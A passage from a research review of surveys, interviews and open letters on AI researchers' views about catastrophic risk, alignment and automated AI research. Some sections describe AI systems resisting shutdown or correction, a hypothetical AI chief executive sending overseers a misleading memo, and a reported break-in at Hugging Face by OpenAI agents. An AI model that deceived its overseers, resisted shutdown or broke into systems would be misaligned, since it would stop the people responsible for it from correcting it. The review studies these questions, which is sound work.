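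Field based his questions on objections that researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. He used the language model Claude to extract the objections, then turned the most common ones into nine statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows seven of the statements, with the average rating for each professional group.

| Statement | Share of all who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
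|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
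| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who expected AIs to remain tools were also more likely to think that the risks were overstated and that they could switch off a badly behaved system. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. He contrasts it with an "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, whose holders expect AIs to develop drives of their own and want researchers to take catastrophe seriously. People with the tool view generally wanted AGI sooner.

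Field grouped opinions rather than people, so his analysis doesn't show how many respondents belong to each camp. Many don't fit neatly into either. If 77 per cent think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent think those risks are overstated, at least 20 per cent must think both. Someone who considers the chance of a catastrophe small but not negligible could sensibly hold both views.

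Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by their views, according to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues. The largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 21 per cent were mainly positive, fewer than 10 per cent were sceptical of the technology, and most of the rest had no clear view either way.

The distinction between tools and agents also explains less of Field's results than his labels suggest. Safety researchers and academics differed by only about 0.4 points on whether AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and 0.5 points on whether AIs will remain tools, but by more than 1.6 points on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. The two groups seem to disagree more about whether people could deal with advanced AI than about what it will be like.

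However, the survey included very few safety researchers. Field's percentages by profession fit a total of 86 people, which would include eight safety researchers and 14 people from industry, while the safety researchers' averages fit a group of seven. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, so their near-unanimity about the off switch may partly reflect discussions there.

Field's respondents all answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in makes it harder to think of AI as a passive tool. Someone who holds the tool view could still reply that engineers had given the agents a task, and that agents can do a task harmfully without any drive for self-preservation.

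### Knowledge of the safety literature

Field claims that the least concerned researchers were also the least familiar with safety research. He tested this with four terms, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. For example, the complaints assistant described earlier in this report can't close complaints once somebody switches it off. If it were capable enough to plan around that, it would have a reason to stay on, even though nobody had given it a wish to survive. More computing power and money would also help it, as they would help with almost any goal.

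Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Another 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and the rest knew a little. Field's abstract says that only 21 per cent had *heard* of the term, which understates how many had. Scalable oversight was unfamiliar to 58 per cent, and the alignment problem to a third.

Specialist terms are often unfamiliar to people outside the speciality. Field also asked about established machine learning ideas, and 43 per cent of respondents did not know empirical risk minimisation, a basic principle of machine learning theory. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, but less than half as many knew the term for this idea, instrumental convergence, well or fairly well.

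Respondents who were more familiar with safety concepts tended to be more concerned, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The difference looks larger for scalable oversight. Among respondents who knew that term well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

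Part of this gap comes from the safety researchers, who know the terms because they work on the subject. The 15 per cent is about four of 26 people. If all seven safety researchers were among the 26, leaving them out would raise the figure to about 21 per cent. With so few people, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

Even a strong correlation would not show that ignorance causes scepticism. Researchers who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it, just as most people who don't believe in astrology have never studied it. Something else could also cause both. For example, a student with friends in safety research will probably pick up both their vocabulary and their worries.

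Field's survey included an experiment that bears on this. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts:

- an essay by Russell on alignment;
- Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies in general;
- part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of rapid progress towards AGI;
- a WIRED article on preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as the comparison.

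Respondents rated the nine statements again after reading. If a lack of information were the main cause of low concern, the three safety texts should have increased concern more than the WIRED article. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field could not show that the texts had caused the change, and the safety texts had about the same effect as the WIRED article. Respondents found Russell's essay the most convincing.

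This counts against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument once. But it provides little evidence about whether longer study would change their minds, because each text took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people continued past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. A fair test would randomly assign researchers to a course on AI safety or another subject and ask for their views a year later. Without such a test, the most informative evidence comes from long interviews in which researchers heard the arguments and could respond.

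Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. That limited claim is reasonable, but his results don't justify calling the link between unfamiliarity and scepticism strong. They fit at least as well with the possibility that people who already take the risks seriously choose to read about them.

### Which harms deserve attention now

O'Donovan and colleagues gave respondents a list of possible harms from AI. They did not ask for probabilities because they thought such questions hid uncertainty and imposed one idea of risk. Researchers most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, the same top three as in a survey of the British public.

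They also asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A team member read the 3,718 answers and assigned each one to up to three categories.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Poor public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
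| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise the last figure. They conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal technology" and present their results as a correction to talk of speculative, long-term risks.

The ranking depends partly on how finely the categories divide the answers. Alignment, existential risk, advanced AI (2.0 per cent), general worries about safety (1.6) and the loss of human agency (1.0) are all separate categories. Together they reach 12 per cent, more than any single category in the table, although some answers may be counted twice. Combining the categories about how people use AI produces a larger total, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Researchers were clearly more concerned about what people do with AI than about AI escaping control, but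 the 3 per cent figure understates their interest in control.

Researchers can also take a risk seriously without it being their greatest worry. Someone could think AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction, the median answer in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and still name misinformation as their greatest worry because it is happening now. The UCL finding that few researchers put extinction first is therefore consistent with the AI Impacts results, and it matters to anyone deciding what to fund or discuss.

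According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 per cent of the respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 per cent thought the two were about equal, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports that respondents nevertheless considered it more important for society to debate the risks than the benefits. Tech Brew also pointed out that the survey predated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The response rate was 7.6 per cent, lower than in any of the AI Impacts surveys, and the sample included people who apply AI in other sciences as well as people who develop it.

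AAAI's respondents had similar priorities. Asked about the most pressing ethical challenges, 75 per cent chose misinformation, 59 per cent privacy and 49 per cent responsibility.

In the AAAI report, Russell and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University give a historical reason why researchers who share these concerns may avoid talking about extinction. AI went through several "winters", when funding and interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much. Researchers who stayed in the field learned not to speculate about the future, so philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead. Researchers working on present harms found more support in the field, and some suspected companies of talking about extreme outcomes to distract from damage they were already doing. Conitzer and Russell doubt that a company benefits from saying its product might end humanity, but they agree that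 present harms deserve attention.

They also call the split between the two communities artificial, and 56 per cent of those who answered wanted closer coordination. The 2022 language survey offers some support for the view that the split is artificial. Women and members of underrepresented minorities were more likely than other respondents to consider an AI catastrophe plausible (46 and 53 per cent, against 36 per cent overall). Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may have less faith that future technology will be managed well because present technology has disproportionately harmed them.

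### The case for each side

According to Field, Yann LeCun puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, a member of AAAI's panels in 2009 and 2025, makes a more modest claim. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that AI Impacts asked many of its questions from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that HLMI will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich wanted a careful analysis of particular risks, and policies to reduce them, rather than a measure of how much people should worry.

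On this view, the argument that AI could cause human extinction assumes that someone will build a machine that doesn't yet exist, that it will have drives nobody gave it, and that people will fail to stop it. Each step is uncertain, and there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability. Several of Field's respondents made a related complaint about Aschenbrenner-style forecasts, that upward trends don't have to continue. Fraud, bias and surveillance, by contrast, already have victims whom researchers can count. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's description of AI as a normal technology leads to a similar conclusion, that institutions should deal with the systems people use now.

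The worried researchers also disagree about the size of the risk. Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent. Few of his colleagues would defend that figure, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also believe intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Conitzer and Russell start from the difficulty of stating an objective correctly, which they call the King Midas problem, after the king who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. They argue that, because of instrumental convergence, a very capable system with a slightly wrong objective would have a reason to resist correction, and people might be unable to overrule it.

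This argument assumes that people will keep trying to build AGI, but not that it will arrive soon. It also doesn't require the machine to be conscious or malicious, or to work like today's language models. Conitzer and Russell add that existing alignment methods are extremely brittle, so developers can't yet count on solving the problem in time.

The least certain step is from a badly stated objective to a system that resists correction. A program that answers a question and stops has little use for money or self-preservation, while one that runs a business for months has more. Sceptics have the stronger case about the first kind of system, but companies have good commercial reasons to build the second. An off switch is a weaker safeguard for the second kind, because somebody has to notice the problem in time and be willing to shut down something the business depends on.

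## Interviews and polls of people at the conferences

Interviews let researchers hear an argument about AI risk and object to it, but they give the interviewer more influence over the answers than a questionnaire does.

### Ninety-seven conversations in 2022

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and early March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates randomly selected 92 of them from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. In a Stanford seminar, Gates (2022) said the researchers had papers accepted, which would exclude anyone whose only submission was rejected.

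About two-thirds of the interviewees worked at universities, 21 worked in industry and seven did both. Many were early in their careers, including 38 doctoral students, and only three were full professors. Fifty-seven worked in the United States and four in China, so the interviews provide little evidence about Chinese opinion.

The invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, so people with strong feelings about the subject had no special reason to accept or refuse. This is an advantage over a survey openly about the future of AI.

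Each interview took place over Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began by asking what excited and worried the researcher most about AI, and what the world might look like in 50 years or more. Gates then raised three ideas in order:

1. *General AI.* Will anyone ever build a system with the cognitive abilities to do a job such as chief executive or scientist, and if so, when?
2. *The alignment problem.* Suppose a company makes an AI its chief executive and tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Researchers still find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematics that a system can optimise. Will highly intelligent systems therefore fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and is this dangerous?
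3. *Instrumental incentives.* The AI chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. If it needs their approval, it could send them a one-page memo that leaves out the awkward facts. Will such systems have a reason to avoid being switched off, as the idea of instrumental convergence implies, and is this dangerous?

Seventy-three of the 97 interviewees said at some point that general AI would arrive. Of these, 32 per cent expected it within 50 years and 40 per cent in 50 to 200 years, though some gave more than one answer. Thirty interviewees said at some point that it would never arrive, most often because they could not see current progress leading to it, but nine of them later gave a date.

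Opinion on the other two ideas was more evenly divided.

| Response | Alignment problem | Instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Called the argument valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Answered but never called it valid | 40 | 36 |
| No answer | 2 | 6 |
| Called the argument invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |

Gates counts anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it. By that measure, 58 per cent of those who answered accepted the alignment argument, and 60 per cent accepted the one about instrumental incentives. But at least 18 people called the alignment argument both valid and invalid in the same conversation, and at least 15 did so for instrumental incentives. A questionnaire would have recorded a single answer for each of them. Some were probably changing their minds, while others may have accepted one part of the argument and rejected another.

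Acceptance also varied by research area. About 70 per cent of the 19 researchers in reinforcement learning accepted the alignment argument, compared with about 43 per cent of the 19 in computer vision. Reinforcement learning researchers often see a program earn a high score without doing the task, so they may already have had to fix the kind of problem the argument describes. The groups are small, though, and the analysis compared many of them, so some differences of this size would appear by chance.

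In the 2022 interviews, academics were slightly more likely than industry researchers to accept both arguments, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

### The commonest objections

Researchers who rejected the alignment argument gave several reasons:

- developers will solve such problems in the normal course of their work;
- people have alignment problems too, so a misaligned AI need not be worse than a misaligned person;
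- developers will test a system and correct it before they release it;
- nobody will give a system an objective that causes this kind of harm;
- alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

Researchers who objected to the argument about instrumental incentives most often said that developers would not choose an objective that produced such incentives, or that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine.

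The first objection is convincing for faults that customers notice. A company whose AI chief executive insults clients will fix the problem because it is losing money. The objection is weaker for a fault that raises profits, or that the system has a reason to hide, as in the memo example.

Testing helps only if a system behaves in the test as it will in use, and if the test itself is safe. Making the test safe seemed easy in early 2022, but it has looked harder since the break-in at Hugging Face.

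The comparison with people is a good reply to the claim that every badly specified goal leads to disaster. Companies employ managers whose aims differ from the owners', and they cope through audits, contracts and dismissal. Whether those methods would work on a machine depends on how much more capable it is than the auditors. Gates's interviewees therefore disagreed partly about alignment and partly about how powerful AI will become.

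The developers in Gates's example don't want a manipulative chief executive. They ask for profit and list the exceptions they can think of, so objections about the choice of objective don't address the whole argument. A sceptic would have to show that developers can think of enough exceptions, or that a system can learn the rest from experience.

Other interviewees accepted that AI could be dangerous but had different priorities. Seventeen were more concerned about people misusing AI than about misaligned AI, and 11 thought general AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

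Three-quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard of alignment. Roughly 53 per cent of those who had not heard of alignment accepted the argument, compared with about 64 per cent of those who had. This supports the view that unfamiliarity with the safety literature explains only a small part of researchers' scepticism.

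Gates also asked 41 people how they would like their colleagues' attitudes to change. Eighteen wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety, and 13 thought AI was overhyped.

### What the conversations changed

On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers three yes-or-no questions: whether Gates could publish an anonymous transcript, whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and whether it had led them to do anything new at work. Gates did not contact the other 11 because they had already agreed to share their transcripts.

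Eighty-two of the 86 people emailed replied. Of those 82, 42 (51 per cent) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15 per cent) reported a new action at work. The request about transcripts probably contributed to the very high response rate by giving people a practical reason to answer. Non-response matters much less here than in the large surveys. Whatever the four who didn't reply and the 11 whom Gates didn't email would have answered, the share of all 97 reporting a lasting effect would be between 43 and 59 per cent.

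It is harder to know what the 42 meant, because they were not asked whether they had become more worried, less worried or simply more interested. People who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report a lasting effect (45 per cent) than the rest (about 60 per cent). Some sceptics may have come to take the argument more seriously, while others may have spent an hour working out for the first time why they disagreed with it.

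Oddly, none of the 13 people who said in their interviews that they might be interested in alignment research later reported a new action. The 12 people who did report one had all either said they would not work on alignment or given no answer. A "new action" could be anything from reading an article to starting a project, so the 15 per cent figure doesn't show that the interviews recruited anyone to the field.

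Almost all of the 13 said that to work on the problem, they would need to know more about it, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive. Other interviewees said they had different skills or priorities, or wanted to see the problem in existing systems first. These mostly practical obstacles help explain why many researchers say in surveys that alignment is important and then continue with their own work.

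Gates argued in the seminar that advanced AI might pose an existential risk, and the interviews were discussions in which Gates defended the arguments, so Gates was not a neutral questioner. In the post that released the first transcripts, Gates wrote that coming across as friendly, knowing the arguments well and having a position at Stanford had probably helped. A researcher may call an argument valid partly out of politeness to a pleasant, well-informed interviewer who plainly cares about the subject, and might be harsher with a hostile interviewer or on an anonymous form.

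The analysis is also weakened because one person did most of the sorting of answers into categories, and nobody systematically checked it. Gates did not ask everyone every question, either. For example, 24 of 58 people said they had changed their mind about something during the interview, but Gates tended not to ask those who seemed unlikely to have done so.

Events may also have affected the answers. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way, and Gates thought this might have made some researchers feel that the world was unstable. Several impressive new models, including the image generator DALL-E 2, had appeared by the time the follow-up email went out, and seeing them may have changed how researchers remembered the conversation.

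An experiment could separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the interviewer by randomly assigning researchers to spend an hour discussing AI risk with someone who believes in it, discussing it with someone who doubts it, or discussing another subject. Field's experiment with short texts had a comparison group, which Gates's interviews lacked, but it was too brief to settle the question.

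### Researchers on automating AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked what would happen if AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, and whether this could set off the intelligence explosion that the 2009 AAAI panel had doubted.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight through workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR in 2024. The other ten came through professional contacts and earlier participants, whom the interviewers asked to suggest people who might disagree with them.

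| Participants | Number |
|---|---|
| Current researchers at leading AI companies | 7 |
| Former researchers at those companies | 4 |
| Academics | 9 |
| Other industry | 3 |
| Non-profit organisations | 2 |

The leading companies in the study are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Participants stayed anonymous, which matters for people whose employers might object to frank answers. Interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might speed up research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks were.

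Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants worried that it would amplify other dangers. For example, it could speed up the improvement of AI systems that help design viruses. In 17, participants feared that regulators and institutions would be too slow to adapt. Six participants mentioned a company or country gaining a lead nobody else could close.

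Field and colleagues looked for people who had already written or thought about self-improving AI, and specialists usually consider their subject important, so the result of 20 out of 25 does not show that most AI researchers hold this view. The UCL survey had no such filter, and few researchers in it named existential risk as their main worry. However, that survey asked for a single greatest worry, while Field and colleagues spent most of an hour on one risk.

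Participants agreed more about how AI would develop in the near term than about where it would eventually lead. Seventeen described AI systems that would first help with programming and then gradually take over more of the research. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out an experiment and having a good idea for one, and they often expected having the idea to be harder. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even people with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. Models tend to learn what is typical in their data, so they may be poor at recognising the few valuable ideas.

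Academics and company researchers disagreed mostly about the obstacles to progress. People at the leading companies generally saw a clear path of gradual improvements. Academics' views varied more, and several thought the field would need new ideas first. There were exceptions in both groups. One professor expected AI to optimise its own design through an enormous search, and saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. One company researcher rejected a sudden takeoff, arguing that AI was already speeding up research gradually.

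All the interviewees at leading companies said that colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI and were encouraged to do so. But one doctoral student said that anyone who raised it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all.

Participants offered several explanations for this divide. Company researchers said they had watched AI improve for years while one confident objection after another turned out to be wrong. A professor said academic culture rewards criticism and makes people who don't criticise look uninformed. Some participants pointed out that believers often leave universities to join the companies. Others said companies have a financial reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

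If working at a company changes people's minds, academics who take company jobs should become more convinced after they arrive, whereas if the companies mainly attract believers, they should have been convinced beforehand. One round of interviews can't settle this, but interviewing researchers before and after they change jobs would help. The four former company researchers had mixed views about the path ahead, which fits either explanation.

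The divide is also consistent with Gates's finding that universities and industry hardly differed in 2022. Gates's industry group ranged from small firms to very large companies, while the later study focused on the organisations building the most advanced models. University and industry views may have diverged over those three years, but the difference in who took part could produce the same result.

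Some of the study's headline claims are stronger than its detailed results. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to keep systems capable of advanced research mostly for internal use. In the body of the paper, 20 people gave a clear answer. Ten of them expected this, four expected public release, and six said it would depend on factors such as the company or the government. According to the abstract, "almost all" participants also favoured transparency, but in the body five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. The broader definitions may explain these gaps, but the detailed figures are safer to use.

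Participants disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A forecasting researcher said that a precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger, while a limit on "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but nobody knows exactly when a company has crossed it. Supporters and opponents of red lines both recognised this problem.

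Field and colleagues did not measure how reliably they had sorted the answers. One author devised the categories alone, and the language model Claude sorted participants by position, such as whether they expected public or internal use. The quotations are therefore more dependable than the counts. The reports of more scepticism in China and Europe than in Silicon Valley come from only a few participants.

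Part of the discussion is already out of date. One company researcher suggested watching for AI that could complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that the length of task Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time is at least 16 hours of human work. It also warned that its tests are unreliable above that length. The academics who saw major obstacles in the summer of 2025 were judging earlier systems, but they may still see those obstacles, because a long programming task doesn't require an original research idea.

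### Questions in the hallway

Leo Gao's polls at NeurIPS are much simpler. In *My hobby*, he describes an argument with friends in late 2024 about how far their circle's interest in AGI had cut them off from other people. Gao claimed that half the people at NeurIPS would not know what AGI was, and he settled the argument by asking people at the conference what the letters stood for.

Of the 38 people who answered, 24 (63 per cent) knew what AGI stands for. Several of the others guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and one suggested "Amazon general intelligence". If the 38 were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 47 to 77 per cent. Gao's guess of half is within that range, so the poll neither confirms nor refutes it.

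Gao's sample was not random, because he approached people who were walking through the hall and so missed anyone in a talk or a private meeting. A few people refused to answer. Two more said they knew what AGI stood for but walked away before explaining, and Gao left them out. Counting those two as correct would raise the result only to 65 per cent. Gao always had someone with him when he collected answers, and he noticed that people's enthusiasm varied depending on who it was.

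Critics suggested other reasons for the low score, including that many attendees speak English as a second language and might know the idea under another name. Gao thought this unlikely, because researchers read the literature in English and usually learn its abbreviations. For example, a Chinese researcher would almost certainly recognise "CNN", the usual abbreviation for a type of neural network. Gao did not record anyone's first language, so he couldn't test this with his data. A simple check would be to ask each person about both abbreviations and compare the results.

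Another critic thought some people knew the term but regarded it as hype and didn't want to discuss it. Gao had tried to avoid this by asking what the letters stood for rather than what AGI meant. He reported that those who said no seemed confused rather than dismissive. That is a reasonable answer, but it relies on his impressions of strangers in very short conversations.

Even if the poll is accurate, it measures only whether people know the term "AGI". Someone who has never seen the abbreviation may still have firm views about machines that outperform people, as Gates's interviewees did about alignment. A survey question that uses "AGI" without defining it may confuse a substantial share of recipients. AI Impacts avoids this problem by defining the term it uses, "HLMI".

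Gao repeated the poll with 115 people at NeurIPS in 2025. The text of *My hobby* gives the sample size but not the result. With samples of 38 in 2024 and 115 in 2025, the change would be statistically significant only if the share who knew the term had risen to at least about 79 per cent or fallen to about 44 per cent or less. The polls could therefore have missed a modest rise in awareness.

He also asked 21 people at ICLR in 2025 for their p(doom). The mean was 18.7 per cent and the median 10 per cent, almost exactly the figures from the 2024 AI Impacts survey. The match is probably a coincidence, because if opinions at ICLR varied as widely as in that survey, a sample of 21 could easily have produced a median anywhere from about 1 to 25 per cent. People also mean different things by p(doom), while AI Impacts gave its respondents a written definition of the outcome.

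### A view from the floor

Attendees' accounts can describe what people talked about, but each writer sees very little of the conference. *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* is by a first-time attendee who had recently joined Timaeus, a company that works on the mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. He went partly to meet other AI safety researchers and to present a poster at an interpretability workshop, so he was more likely than most attendees to look for safety research and to notice when it was missing.

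He found "remarkably little" of it in the main poster sessions and estimated that about half a dozen posters, or 0.1 per cent, were specifically about safety. Counts of safety papers, including Silva and Oduro's narrow count, give a share that is many times higher.

The attendee was probably looking in the wrong category. He wrote that safety came under social applications, but many papers on jailbreaks, interpretability or alignment training would fit just as well under language models or deep learning. Spending one minute on each accepted paper would also have taken him about 88 hours. His estimate is better evidence of how hard safety research was to find at NeurIPS than of how much there was. The Atlantic's count of posters with "AGI" in the title can leave a similar impression.

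He also wrote that "apparently few people at NeurIPS even know what AGI stands for". If this refers to Gao's first poll, it misstates the result, because nearly two-thirds of the people polled knew the answer.

His account of the workshops is more reliable, because he spent a whole day at one. He found the safety discussions there and at side events lively, and thought Zeynep Tufekci's keynote suited its audience well. At the interpretability workshop, the main talks dealt with recent difficulties in the field or proposed ways forward. He found them interesting but "not the most uplifting vision". He describes a worry that researchers may not be able to understand what happens inside a model, which is more specific than the fear of losing control that Pariser sensed at The Curve the following year. The two writers also heard from different people, since he was mostly among researchers discussing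 their methods and Pariser was not.

In the exhibition hall, the same attendee saw companies attracting potential recruits with puzzles, robots and free coffee. About half of the exhibitors were finance companies, and the jobs board was always crowded. Many people at NeurIPS are evidently thinking about their next job, which gives some of them a reason to be careful about criticising a possible employer in public. He also warned that visitors to NeurIPS do not see the commercial side of AI, despite the many companies in the hall.

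## Open letters and signed statements on the pace of development

Since 2015, well-known researchers have signed five public statements about advanced AI and asked for very different things in each.

| Date | What the signers asked for | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | 11,251 |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | 31,810 |
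| May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | over 350 at launch |
| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until two conditions hold | 134,015 |
| July 2026 | Tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible | 1,134 at launch |

The signature totals are not comparable because anyone could sign the letters with the most signatures, while only employees of leading AI companies could sign the July 2026 letter.

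### From more research to a conditional ban

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research on making AI do "what we want". Its signers wrote that the same considerations had motivated the AAAI panel of 2009. They did not ask anyone to slow down. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a centre in Cambridge that studies existential risk, reported more than 70 signers on 11 January. By the time AAAI's magazine printed the letter that winter, it had nearly 7,000, including filmmakers and physicists as well as computer scientists.

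Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all signed, although LeCun now disagrees sharply with the other two about the risk of extinction from AI. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel, also signed, as did the three organisers of the symposium on AI and society at NIPS that December.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023, divided the field. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, so that developers and outside experts could write shared safety rules. If the companies did not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. According to Fortune (2023), the first 1,100 or so signers included Elon Musk and the heads of two AI companies. Bengio also signed, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories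 in open letter*.

None of the leading companies paused after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research and products already on sale could continue. But it described the limit as models "larger" than GPT-4. A smaller model can be more powerful than a larger one if its developers train it better. OpenAI had also not published GPT-4's size, so a rival could not have been sure whether its own model was over the limit.

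Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it did not commit anyone to a pause, a law or even a research programme, which helps explain why the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign along with Hinton and Bengio. The statement is good evidence that the signers thought the risk was worth taking seriously, but it gives almost no information about what they wanted done.

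The 2025 statement on superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, was much more demanding. Its signers, again including Hinton and Bengio, called for a "prohibition" on developing such systems until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build them safely. AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures early on, and the total has since passed 134,000.

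A six-month pause ends on a known date unless somebody extends it, while a conditional ban keeps development illegal until supporters of development have persuaded both scientists and the public. The scientific condition would be very hard to meet at present because researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction. Supporters of the ban might reply that researchers shouldn't be building the technology when they disagree this much about the risk.

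### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing progress across all the leading developers.

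A technical tool might let inspectors check what a data centre is used for without seeing a company's secrets. A governance tool might be an agreement on who can order a slowdown and what evidence they would need. The signers did not ask anyone to use such tools now. Gold (2026) overstated the request in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, writing for CNN that they wanted the government to slow AI development. Nolan (2026) was more accurate in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reporting that they wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary.

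The number of signers rose quickly after launch, from 1,134 on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) to 1,324, the highest published figure, which the programmer Simon Willison recorded later. A copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), gives the signers' employers.

| Employer | Signers at launch | Share |
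|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The others worked at firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Thinking Machines. The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* also lists the French company Mistral, bringing the total to about eleven firms. Nearly half of the signers worked at Anthropic, so the list represents opinion there far better than at Google or Meta.

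The signers include research scientists, software engineers, product managers, a recruiter, an account executive and the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. Nobody can calculate the share of researchers from the list, because 267 people signed anonymously, many others gave only an employer, and "member of technical staff" can mean either a researcher or an engineer.

Several signers have been active at the conferences. Dawn Song, now at both Berkeley and Meta, and Victoria Krakovna of Google helped run the 2022 NeurIPS safety workshop. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who polled people in the hallways of NeurIPS, wrote in his comment on the letter that the world was in a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

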